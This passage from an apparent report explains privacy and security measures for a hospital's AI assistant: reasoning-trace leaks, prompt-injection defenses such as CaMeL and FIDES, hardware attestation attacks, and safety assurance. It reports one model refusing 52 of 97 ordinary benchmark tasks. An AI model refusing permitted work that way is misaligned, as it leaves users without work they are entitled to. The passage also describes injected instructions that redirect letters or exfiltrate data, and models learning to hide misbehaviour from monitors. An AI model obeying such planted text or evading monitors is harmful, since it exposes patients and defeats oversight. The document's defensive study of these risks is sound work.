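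This kind of training could also make traces less useful for catching misbehaviour. A model that learns to leave out a patient's details might learn to leave out other things that a reviewer needs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that a model rewarded for traces in which a monitor spots no misbehaviour can learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Puerto and colleagues trained their models on written examples instead of with rewards partly to avoid this, but did not test whether the models' traces remained as informative to a monitor.

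### What redaction costs

The hospital could use software to remove private details from the trace instead of relying on the model to leave them out. The drawback depends on when the software does this.

Green and colleagues used a second model to replace the private details in each trace with placeholders, and the first model then answered from the redacted trace. On average, the models shared 8.13 percentage points fewer of the details the task needed, while their privacy score improved by only 3.13 points. In the hospital, a letter written this way might omit an allergy because the assistant had become too cautious.

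For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, redacting the trace did not change how private the answers were. A further experiment showed that these two models took personal details from the prompt even when the trace contained something different. This is another case of information reaching the answer without passing through the trace, so redacting the trace may not make the letter any more private.

Puerto and colleagues repeated the experiment with software that was given the exact private details in advance. Usefulness still fell in 8 of 12 comparisons. Five of these falls, all on the password test, were between 5 and 11 percentage points, and the other three were negligible.

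The hospital can avoid making the letter worse by redacting the trace after the assistant has finished, but this makes the reasoning harder for the reviewing doctor to check. Suppose the assistant wrote in the trace that the patient's kidney function is 28, so the dose should be halved. With the number removed, the doctor can see that the assistant considered the kidneys but can't tell whether it read the result correctly. Redaction is also least reliable for the kind of secret that Qiao and colleagues studied, because a sentence that combines harmless facts into a diagnosis may contain no name or number for the software to find.

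### Older explanations have the same problem

Explanations leaked data long before language models wrote reasoning traces. Feature attribution, for example, scores how strongly each part of an input influenced a prediction, and it produced the highlighted X-rays that clinicians saw in the experiment on respiratory failure. Attributions can expose patients in the model's training data, whereas traces mostly expose the patient whose record the model is processing.

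A simple model shows how. Suppose it gives a diagnosis the probability *p* = σ(*w* · *x*), where *x* is the list of a patient's measurements, *w* is the list of learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A common attribution score is the rate at which *p* changes when measurement *i* changes, which is

*w*ᵢ × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If the model has closely learned one patient's record and gives her diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the last two factors multiply to about 0.01. For a similar patient whose record was not in the training data, it might give a probability of 0.80, and the factors multiply to 0.16. The second patient's scores are therefore about 16 times larger. A service that hides its probabilities but publishes these scores still reveals how confident the model is, and an attacker can use that confidence for membership inference.

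Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that attributions based on such rates of change can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Attributions made by altering the input and watching the output were more resistant. Rescaling every explanation to the same total would remove the difference in size, but the attribution would still show which features matter. Liu, Wu and colleagues used that information in *Please Tell Me More* (2024). When they altered the features marked as important, the model's confidence generally fell further for training records than for others.

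### Hidden and summarised traces

Commercial providers have mostly stopped showing raw traces. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hide the trace or return a summary, partly to limit leaks and partly to stop competitors from training models on the traces. To avoid storing the full trace themselves, they send it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request.

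Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover the text of the encrypted traces. They did so for 315,320 blocks found in public code repositories, and the text contained 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Only about one block in 860 would contain personal data if each item were in a separate block, but the people who had published the logs could not have known it was there. Some had tried to clean their logs first but missed the data in the blocks because they could not read them. In other cases, the personal data came from the model's memory of earlier sessions rather than the user's input. The researchers reported the flaw to the providers and proposed fixes.

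A hospital that stored such blocks would keep patient data that its staff could not search, correct or selectively delete, so it should treat an encrypted trace as a copy of everything in the model's context.

Hiding a trace also makes the system harder to check. Qiao and colleagues could not measure leaks in GPT-5.4's reasoning because no trace was available, and Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because the traces of many commercial models are hidden. A reviewer can read a summary instead, but it may leave out the sentence the reviewer needs. In more than half of the cases in Young's experiment with planted hints, the model mentioned the hint's source only in the trace, so a summary that left out such remarks would remove most of the evidence that the hint had influenced the model.

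Hiding the trace does not hide everything the model worked out in it. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and for 25% of those who did not. It said "no" for most of the people it did give an answer for. If half the people had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability for any one of them from 50% to 75%. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse, so its refusals revealed information about the diagnosis.

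### Traces for authorised reviewers only

The hospital's best option is probably to show the full trace to the doctor who signs the letter and to hardly anyone else. She is already allowed to read the patient's record, so a trace about that patient tells her little that she could not look up. In terms of contextual integrity, sharing the same information with her is appropriate because she is a proper recipient. Software should still withhold any trace that mentions a different patient, as a trace could if the assistant remembers earlier tasks.

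Under this arrangement, fewer people can find mistakes. The family doctor can't see why the assistant changed a medicine, and the supplier's engineers can't study a failure without a redacted copy or special permission. Outside assessors would need their own terms of access. The hospital also has to decide how long to keep the traces. Deleting them once the doctor has signed protects patients' privacy best, but if a wrong dose comes to light a month later, nobody can look up what the assistant wrote about it.

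The model's supplier would also have to provide the full trace. A hospital that rents a model with hidden reasoning can't give its doctors a trace that the hospital itself can't read. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers would avoid this problem.

### The right to an explanation

Courts have to settle the same conflict when a person demands an explanation and the organisation replies that giving one would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her did not explain the refusal, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

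An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman needed the formula behind her score, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own. The list would have let her check whether the company had treated her like everybody else, but it would also have contained other people's data.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain terms, so that she can understand how it used her data and contest the result. This duty applies even if the system is complicated. A formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet the requirement, because neither is concise or easy to understand.

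A raw reasoning trace would probably also fail this test. It can run to many pages, and if it leaves out what caused the decision, it does not describe the procedure the system actually applied. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This explanation needs no trace and need not mention anyone else's data. Researchers test the faithfulness of traces in much the same way.

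A company that believes the explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that, as a rule, deny access when it would reveal a trade secret, such as one in Austria.

These rules cover decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A discharge letter that a doctor has properly reviewed would probably fall outside them. The rules would very likely apply if the hospital let the assistant refuse patients a place in a rehabilitation clinic without human review.

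The court's solution amounts to restricting the evidence to an authorised reviewer and has similar drawbacks. The person affected has to trust somebody else's check. In Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, lawyers predict more work for the authorities and further disputes about when and how companies should consult them. The authority also needs the skill to examine what it receives. An expert can check a credit formula line by line, but an authority could not read the reason for a refusal from a language model's billions of parameters. Cryptographic proofs could confirm, without revealing anyone's data, that a particular model produced the decision, but the authority would still have to find out why.

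## Can the software and hardware around a model enforce what the model cannot promise?

A hospital that lets only one doctor see a reasoning trace relies on ordinary access controls, not on the model's behavior. The hospital can control everything the assistant reads and does in the same way. It treats the model as untrusted, much as a web browser treats the pages it displays, and puts a smaller program between the model and everything else. That program allows or blocks each of the model's requests, such as a request to read a file or send a letter. Programmers can read the program's rules line by line, test them, and sometimes prove that they hold.

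Filters that only look for bad text have not been enough, because an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version gets through. Models trained to resist such instructions have the same weakness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

### Giving the model less

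The simplest protection is to keep data away from the model. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. For a discharge summary, the hospital's software could fetch the diagnoses, test results, medicines and allergies from the current stay and leave out the social worker's file. The assistant then couldn't leak that file, even if it followed a planted instruction. But somebody has to decide in advance which information the assistant needs for the summary. A rule that excludes all nursing notes could omit an important one, such as a record of a rash after the first dose of penicillin.

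Software can also check who will read the result before it gives the model any data. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes such a rule for assistants that remember conversations with several people. Every stored fact carries an audience, meaning the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Before each reply, the software works out who will see it. It adds a fact to the context only if all of those people belong to the fact's audience:

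*V* ⊆ Aud(*F*),

where *V* is the set of people who will see the reply, Aud(*F*) is the audience of fact *F*, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the software can't tell who is in the conversation, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only public facts.

Suppose the audience for the nurse's remark about the patient's marriage is the ward staff. That excludes the family doctor, so the remark never enters the model's context when the assistant writes to the practice. A filter on the finished letter would act only after the model had processed the remark and perhaps included a hint of it. Applied literally, though, the rule would also withhold the diagnosis, because the family doctor wasn't there when the ward staff recorded it. The hospital would have to give diagnoses a wider audience than private remarks, and somebody would have to sort the entries correctly. Liu accepts that the rule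 will block too much because letting software guess who else may know a fact could cause new leaks.

The rule also limits how far planted text can spread, because a false fact can reach only the audience of the conversation in which somebody planted it, though it can still mislead them. No forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 invented scenarios. The rule excludes such facts by definition, so the test mainly shows that the software applied it correctly. When the system had merged facts from several audiences into one summary, it could no longer match each fact to its audience, so it withheld the summary from everyone except the assistant's owner.

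### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

Even with less data, the assistant has to handle a patient's secrets and text from outsiders in the same task. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and has ordinary software block the flows that the labels forbid. The idea comes from military computing. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out two rules to protect secrets:

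- No reading up. A program with clearance for one level of secrecy can't read data from a higher level.
- No writing down. A program working with secret data can't write to a less secret place.

The second rule assumes that the program may be dishonest or manipulated. A program with a patient's record open can't post anything to a public web page, not even the hospital's opening hours, because nobody can be sure what else the post would contain.

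A few years later Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect data from corruption:

- No reading down. A trusted program can't read less trustworthy data.
- No writing up. A program can't change data that is more trustworthy than the program itself.

Under Biba's rules, an anonymous email cannot influence the program that calculates doses or alter the list of medicines. Applied strictly, the rules would also stop the hospital assistant from reading any outside letter. Biba also described a milder version, in which a program may read untrustworthy data but then drops to that data's level of trust. Systems for AI agents generally build on this version.

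The labels also need a rule for mixtures, since a discharge letter draws on many sources. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read a piece of data and the people who could have written it. When an agent combines data *x* with data *y*, the lists combine as follows:

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

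writers(*x* with *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means keeping only the names on both lists, and ∪ means keeping every name on either. Suppose the ward doctor, the family doctor and the patient may read the test results, while the ward doctor and the nurse may read a nursing note. Then only the ward doctor may read a paragraph that draws on both. Mixing data can therefore make it more secret or less trusted, but never the reverse.

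Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used, so the software applies the combined label of everything the model has read to everything it writes. A single restricted nursing note in the context would stop the whole letter from going to the family doctor, even if the model ignored the note. This gives the hospital a second reason to minimise data, because every unnecessary document may limit what the assistant can do.

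### A record, an outside email and a blocked letter

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a patient's stay, take account of an email from an outside clinic, and send the letter to the family doctor. Somebody has planted an instruction in the email to send the letter to a different address. Costa and colleagues give two rules that software can check before each action. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending a letter, only if untrusted data did not influence it. The second allows information to go only to people its label permits to read it.

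| Step | Who may read what the model writes | Trusted? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The doctor gives the task | Anyone | Yes | Starts the assistant |
| 2. The assistant reads the patient's record | The care team and the family doctor | Yes | Allows it and shortens the list of readers |
| 3. The assistant reads the outside email | The care team and the family doctor | No | Allows it and lowers the level of trust |
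| 4. The assistant tries to send the letter to the planted address | The care team and the family doctor | No | Blocks it under both rules |
| 5. The assistant tries to send the letter to the family doctor | The care team and the family doctor | No | Blocks it under the first rule |

The software can block step 4 without finding the planted sentence, because the address does not belong to anyone on the list of readers and because the model had read an untrusted email. Rewording the email would not change either fact.

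The drawback is that the software blocks a legitimate letter in step 5. The family doctor is the right recipient, but the assistant chose to send the letter after reading untrusted text. The hospital could ask a doctor to approve each blocked letter, but people who get too many requests tend to start approving everything. A better solution is to decide where the letter will go before the model reads the email.

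### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates these two jobs, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and turns it into a short computer program. For the discharge letter, the program would fetch the record and the email, have them summarised, look up the family doctor's address in the official register, and send the summary there. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the record and the email and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program and passes results between steps without showing them to the planner, so the planted sentence can't add a step.

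The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023. If the plan takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and anything derived from the email inherits the email's label. Before each action, the software checks these labels against written policies. CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan and that data flows only where the policies allow. Somebody has to write and update those policies, which the paper acknowledges is a burden.

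Separating planning from reading can also reduce what a model's supplier learns. Reading a document is easier than planning a task, so the hospital could rent a powerful planner and run a smaller reading model on its own computers. The supplier would see the doctor's request but not the patient's record.

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results as usual. When a result would lower the trust level of the planner's context, the software stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner can insert the contents of email 1 into a letter without seeing them, or pass them to a separate model that has no tools.

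The planner can also ask that model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether email 1 requests a follow-up appointment. A yes or no cannot contain a planted instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to see the answer and act on it. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer that leads the planner to schedule an unnecessary appointment.

FIDES guarantees that an agent won't copy secrets directly to places where they don't belong, but it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent writes to an HIV pharmacy only about patients with HIV, anyone who sees that it wrote there learns the diagnosis without opening the message. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because closing the gap would mean forbidding nearly every outside action once an agent had read a secret.

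### What the protection costs

The usual test for these systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases built around planted instructions. The tasks are set in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running GPT-4o. The first four columns of figures show the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

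| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Label checks alone stopped every attack, but they halved the ordinary agent's average success rate. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with about 42% for the ordinary agent. The gap grew to 16 percentage points with o1, a model trained for reasoning.

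Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. The hospital would have the same problem if it wanted the assistant to book the repeat blood test that an outside clinic requested. A doctor would have to confirm the request, or the hospital would have to verify the sender and decide to trust letters from that clinic.

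The attack figures also make the defense look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers marked as untrusted every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks use. A hospital doesn't know in advance where an attacker will plant an attack, so it would have to either distrust more of its data, and therefore block more letters, or risk trusting the field the attacker uses.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. In another group's rerun, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 31.0% of a broader set of tasks and blocked 99.3% of attacks. It completed no tasks for three of the agents in that set, which handled shopping,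 daily errands and work on GitHub, because its planner couldn't write a full plan for those tasks in advance.

A low attack success rate means little without the task success rate, because an agent that does nothing is hard to hijack. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection in its tests came in runs where the agent did not finish the user's task. Often the agent fetched some bills or emails and then stopped.

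Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between these results and the designers' own. CaMeL's planner writes its program before receiving any results, so it needs an exact description of the form each tool's results will take. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit this, so Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add it, as CaMeL's designers had. The policies matter too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

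More capable models generally handle the restrictions better. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five models, four of which appear in the table. They set no policies on data, so the results cover only CaMeL's protection of the plan. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, also protects messages between agents.

| Model | Tasks completed: unprotected | Tasks completed: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: unprotected | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL in each agent |
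|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, which partly explains its low task completion rates. Of the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

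No AgentDojo attack succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, so adding CaMeL lowered its task success by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and the test with 272,000 attacks suggests that people who keep trying will find one that works. The hospital has to decide whether to accept more failed tasks in exchange for a guarantee against attacks that nobody has written yet. For a task as predictable as a discharge letter, there may be few extra failures, because the plan hardly changes from one patient to the next.

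### When one agent gives orders to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately left a gap. In their demonstration, one agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

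The first two agents to handle the planted text, the database reader and the coordinator, kept it away from their planners. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusts every request. The messaging agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, and its software is designed to reject any instruction that contains text from a tool.

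The same thing could happen if the hospital's assistant asked a separate mailing agent to send its letters. The family doctor's practice may also have its own assistant, and the hospital can't make that assistant keep instructions and data apart.

### False data in a sound plan

A fixed plan can still contain choices. If the plan is to recommend half the usual dose when a patient's kidney function is below 30, anyone who can change the test result can change the recommendation without planting an instruction. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, with plans that try to cover every situation the agent might meet. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

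Such a plan usually includes closing any cookie notice that a website displays. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan correctly by clicking on the notice, which took it to a site that an attacker could control.

Labels, like provenance records, show where data came from but not whether it is true. A kidney result from the hospital's own laboratory system would carry a trusted label even if a clerk had mistyped it.

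### Holes in the enforcing software

The software that enforces the rules can itself have flaws. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a public marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a patient does not have HIV. For a patient with HIV, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret. The marker stays "yes", and anyone allowed to read public data can learn the diagnosis from it.

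The second leak comes from retries. Whether a policy blocks an action can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact. CaMeL's software tries again after a failure, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to collect these facts, and twenty are enough to single out one patient among a million.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in the proof-checking language Lean that secret inputs can't affect public results, and that untrusted inputs can't affect trusted ones unless the program explicitly allows it. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a task. The one deliberate exception is that an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes.

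On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL running without its policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The hospital would still depend on people to label its data correctly and write sensible policies, because the proof doesn't cover the labels or the choice of policies.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the plan before any of it runs. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so a plan that omits a required doctor's signature would fail at the last step, after all the other work. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. A hospital could require that no letter leaves before a doctor signs it, and that the assistant eventually sends every signed letter. If the search finds a violation,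 the planner receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the method sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Protecting data from the company that runs the computer

These rules protect patients only if nobody tampers with the software that applies them. If a hospital rents its computers, the supplier's staff could change the software or read the patient's record from the machine's memory. Confidential computing uses the hardware to make both harder. The processor encrypts the memory that a program uses, so the machine's other software and its administrators can read only scrambled data. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hospital compares the hash with the one for the approved version and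 sends data only if they match.

WhatsApp has used this approach since 2025 to summarise people's unread messages. Its owner, Meta, designed the service, called Private Processing, so that Meta itself can't read the messages. The user's phone first checks the attestation against a public record of approved software. It then encrypts the messages so that only the approved software can read them, and sends them through another company's relay so that Meta can't easily tell whose they are. Meta says the service doesn't keep the messages afterwards. A hospital could ask a supplier to protect patient records in a similar way.

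In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this kind of protection. The Battering RAM attack on Intel and AMD systems used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, published in October, worked on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. These processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. The researchers exploited this to recover keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could pass off a machine they control as a protected one.

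Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the technology to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That limitation matters to a hospital that wants protection from its supplier, because the supplier has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for a remote intruder or a curious administrator. To protect itself from a supplier willing to open its own machines, the hospital has to rely on contracts, inspections and locked doors, or keep the servers in its own building.

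Attestation also shows only which model ran, not that it reasoned well or that nobody had tampered with it before the hospital approved it.

### Proving which model wrote a letter

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an output, and it doesn't rely on a chip manufacturer. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each output, it creates a proof that the committed weights produced that output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the supplier can also keep the input, such as a patient's record, hidden. A regulator could use this to confirm that a hospital's letters came from the model it had approved and not a cheaper substitute.

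The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed, because the proof has to account for every arithmetic operation in the model. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed under 15 minutes to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. The model does the calculation in only seconds. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.

Researchers have since published faster methods, but proving an output still takes far more computation than producing it. If one 15-minute proof could cover a whole letter, a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would need about 12.5 hours of proving time daily. That might be feasible for a model of this size, but the leading commercial models are much larger. Like attestation, the proof doesn't show whether the letter is correct.

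## What evidence would justify trusting such a system with sensitive work?

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can establish which model wrote a letter, but the hospital still has to decide whether that model's letters are good enough to send. It can measure common errors by running the assistant on many records and counting the mistakes. Rare errors take far more letters to measure, and the hospital learns little about what an attacker could do by counting ordinary mistakes.

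### How rare does a failure have to be?

Safety engineers set a limit on failures before they build a system. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic systems that prevent harm, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that act about once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits range from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. For functions that act often or all the time, they range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the looser limit of each range.

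| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The test figures follow from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less:

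(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 trials. Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the strictest in the standard, takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten that to 34 years, if the testers could supply enough realistic situations.

Although a discharge letter isn't an emergency shutdown, the IET guide lists health record systems and some clinical decision support among the systems that may need this treatment. If the hospital accepts one seriously wrong letter in 10,000, it would need 30,000 letters with no serious errors to show that the assistant meets that standard. At 50 letters a day, that would take 600 days. The hospital could run old records through the assistant much faster, but a clinician would have to check each letter, which would take 5,000 hours at ten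 minutes a letter. One seriously wrong letter would raise the number needed to about 47,000. If clinicians notice only 80% of wrong letters, the hospital would need 37,500 letters even if they found no errors.

The letters also have to come from the same system. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the hospital has about 9,100 letters from the old model, enough to show a rate below roughly one in 3,000, and none from the new one. A target of one in 10,000 is also lenient by the standard's measure. At this hospital it allows one seriously wrong letter every 200 days, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is 20 times the loosest hourly limit in the table.

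The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI system meets even the minimum rates in the standards. It recommends adding other kinds of argument, such as those based on analysis of the design.

### Why the arithmetic fails against an attacker

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test records resemble the records the assistant will meet. A failure rate is an average over inputs:

failure rate = sum over all inputs *x* of P(*x* arrives) × P(the system fails on *x*).

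Testing on ordinary records estimates how often the assistant fails when each kind of record arrives at its usual frequency. An attacker can change those frequencies. If the assistant misreads an unusual medicines table that appears in one record in a million, a test on 30,000 records would miss the problem 97% of the time, but an attacker who sends only records with that table raises the failure rate to 100%. No number of ordinary test records can rule out such an attack, least of all one that uses a backdoor, because ordinary records almost never contain its trigger.

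The IET guide separates the inputs a system should expect in its intended use from those it may receive when another component breaks or somebody attacks it. The hospital needs evidence of how the system handles all three kinds of input, and evidence about one kind doesn't show how it handles the others.

Hiring people to attack the assistant is still worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. If skilled testers fail to redirect a letter in two weeks, the hospital has learned that people with their skill, budget and access didn't manage it in that time, though a more patient attacker might. For security, an argument about how the system works is usually stronger evidence than a count of test results. For example, planted text can't redirect a letter if ordinary software chooses the address and the model has no other way to send anything. That argument applies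 even to attacks nobody has thought of, provided the software does what its designers intended.

### Existing standards first, then equivalent principles, then a safeguard

The IET doesn't tell engineers to keep AI out of safety work, and it doesn't exempt AI from the usual rules either. Its advice amounts to an order of preference:

1. Apply the existing safety standards wherever they fit. They fit the software that fetches the record, checks the doctor's signature and sends the letter. They even fit the program that trains a neural network, which is ordinary code.
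2. Where they don't fit, satisfy the same principles by other methods and justify the choice. The standards expect engineers to trace each behaviour back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a trained model. The hospital would have to argue from independent test data, checks for bias and an analysis of what happens when the model is wrong.
3. Where that justification isn't good enough, don't let safety depend on the AI. Put a conventional safeguard between the model and the harm, such as a physical guard around a machine or a fixed rule that blocks outputs outside safe limits.

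For the hospital, the safeguard could be a small program that compares every dose in the letter with the prescription in the record and holds back any letter that doesn't match. This greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the model gets a dose wrong in fewer than one letter in 100, and the checker misses fewer than one wrong dose in 100. If the two fail independently, fewer than one letter in 10,000 goes out with a wrong dose. Showing the first rate takes 300 letters without a wrong dose, and showing the second takes 300 planted errors that the checker catches. That is 600 trials, compared with 30,000 to test the combined rate directly. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%.

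The model's quality still matters with the safeguard in place. The IET warns that an AI component may trigger a safety system more often than its designers planned for. If the model's error rate rose from 1% to 10%, the same checker would let ten times as many wrong doses through.

In 2024 the IET found no general agreement on what counts as enough assurance for AI in safety work. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, had just sorted uses of AI by how directly they affect safety and how far engineers can justify the technology. The bodies planned to turn the report into preliminary requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in 2026.

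The guide sets out ten "pillars" of assurance, from hazard analysis to law and ethics, and matches them to the stages of a system's life. The table gives a selection, with hypothetical examples from the hospital.

| Stage | What the IET recommends | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ask how each function could go wrong, with prompts such as "none", "too much", "too late" and "other than", and include a data scientist | No allergies listed, ten times the dose, a letter that arrives after the tablets run out, another patient's letter |
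| Specification | Work out the requirements from the hazards, not from whatever data is available | Require every allergy in the letter, even if old letters often left them out |
| Data | Keep test data independent of training data, look for bias and cover rare but foreseeable cases | A separate team picks the test records and includes children and transplant patients |
| Design | Add a layer of fixed rules that keeps outputs within safe limits | The dose checker, and a doctor's signature before dispatch |
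| Operation | Watch for data that drifts away from what the model learned, and retest the assistant as one would a member of staff | The laboratory starts to report kidney function in different units |
| Change | Analyse the effects, rerun the original tests and update the assurance case before the system returns to service | The supplier replaces the model |
| Disposal | Remove the data that the system still holds | Delete the fine-tuned model, the stored traces and the logs |

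Security applies at every stage. The IET also warns that the pillars can conflict, so a change that satisfies one may weaken the case for another. For instance, longer logs make faults easier to trace but expose more data if they are stolen.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case organizes this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument must be defensible and concern a particular context. For example, an assurance case for a model that drafts discharge letters at one hospital doesn't cover using the same model in an emergency department.

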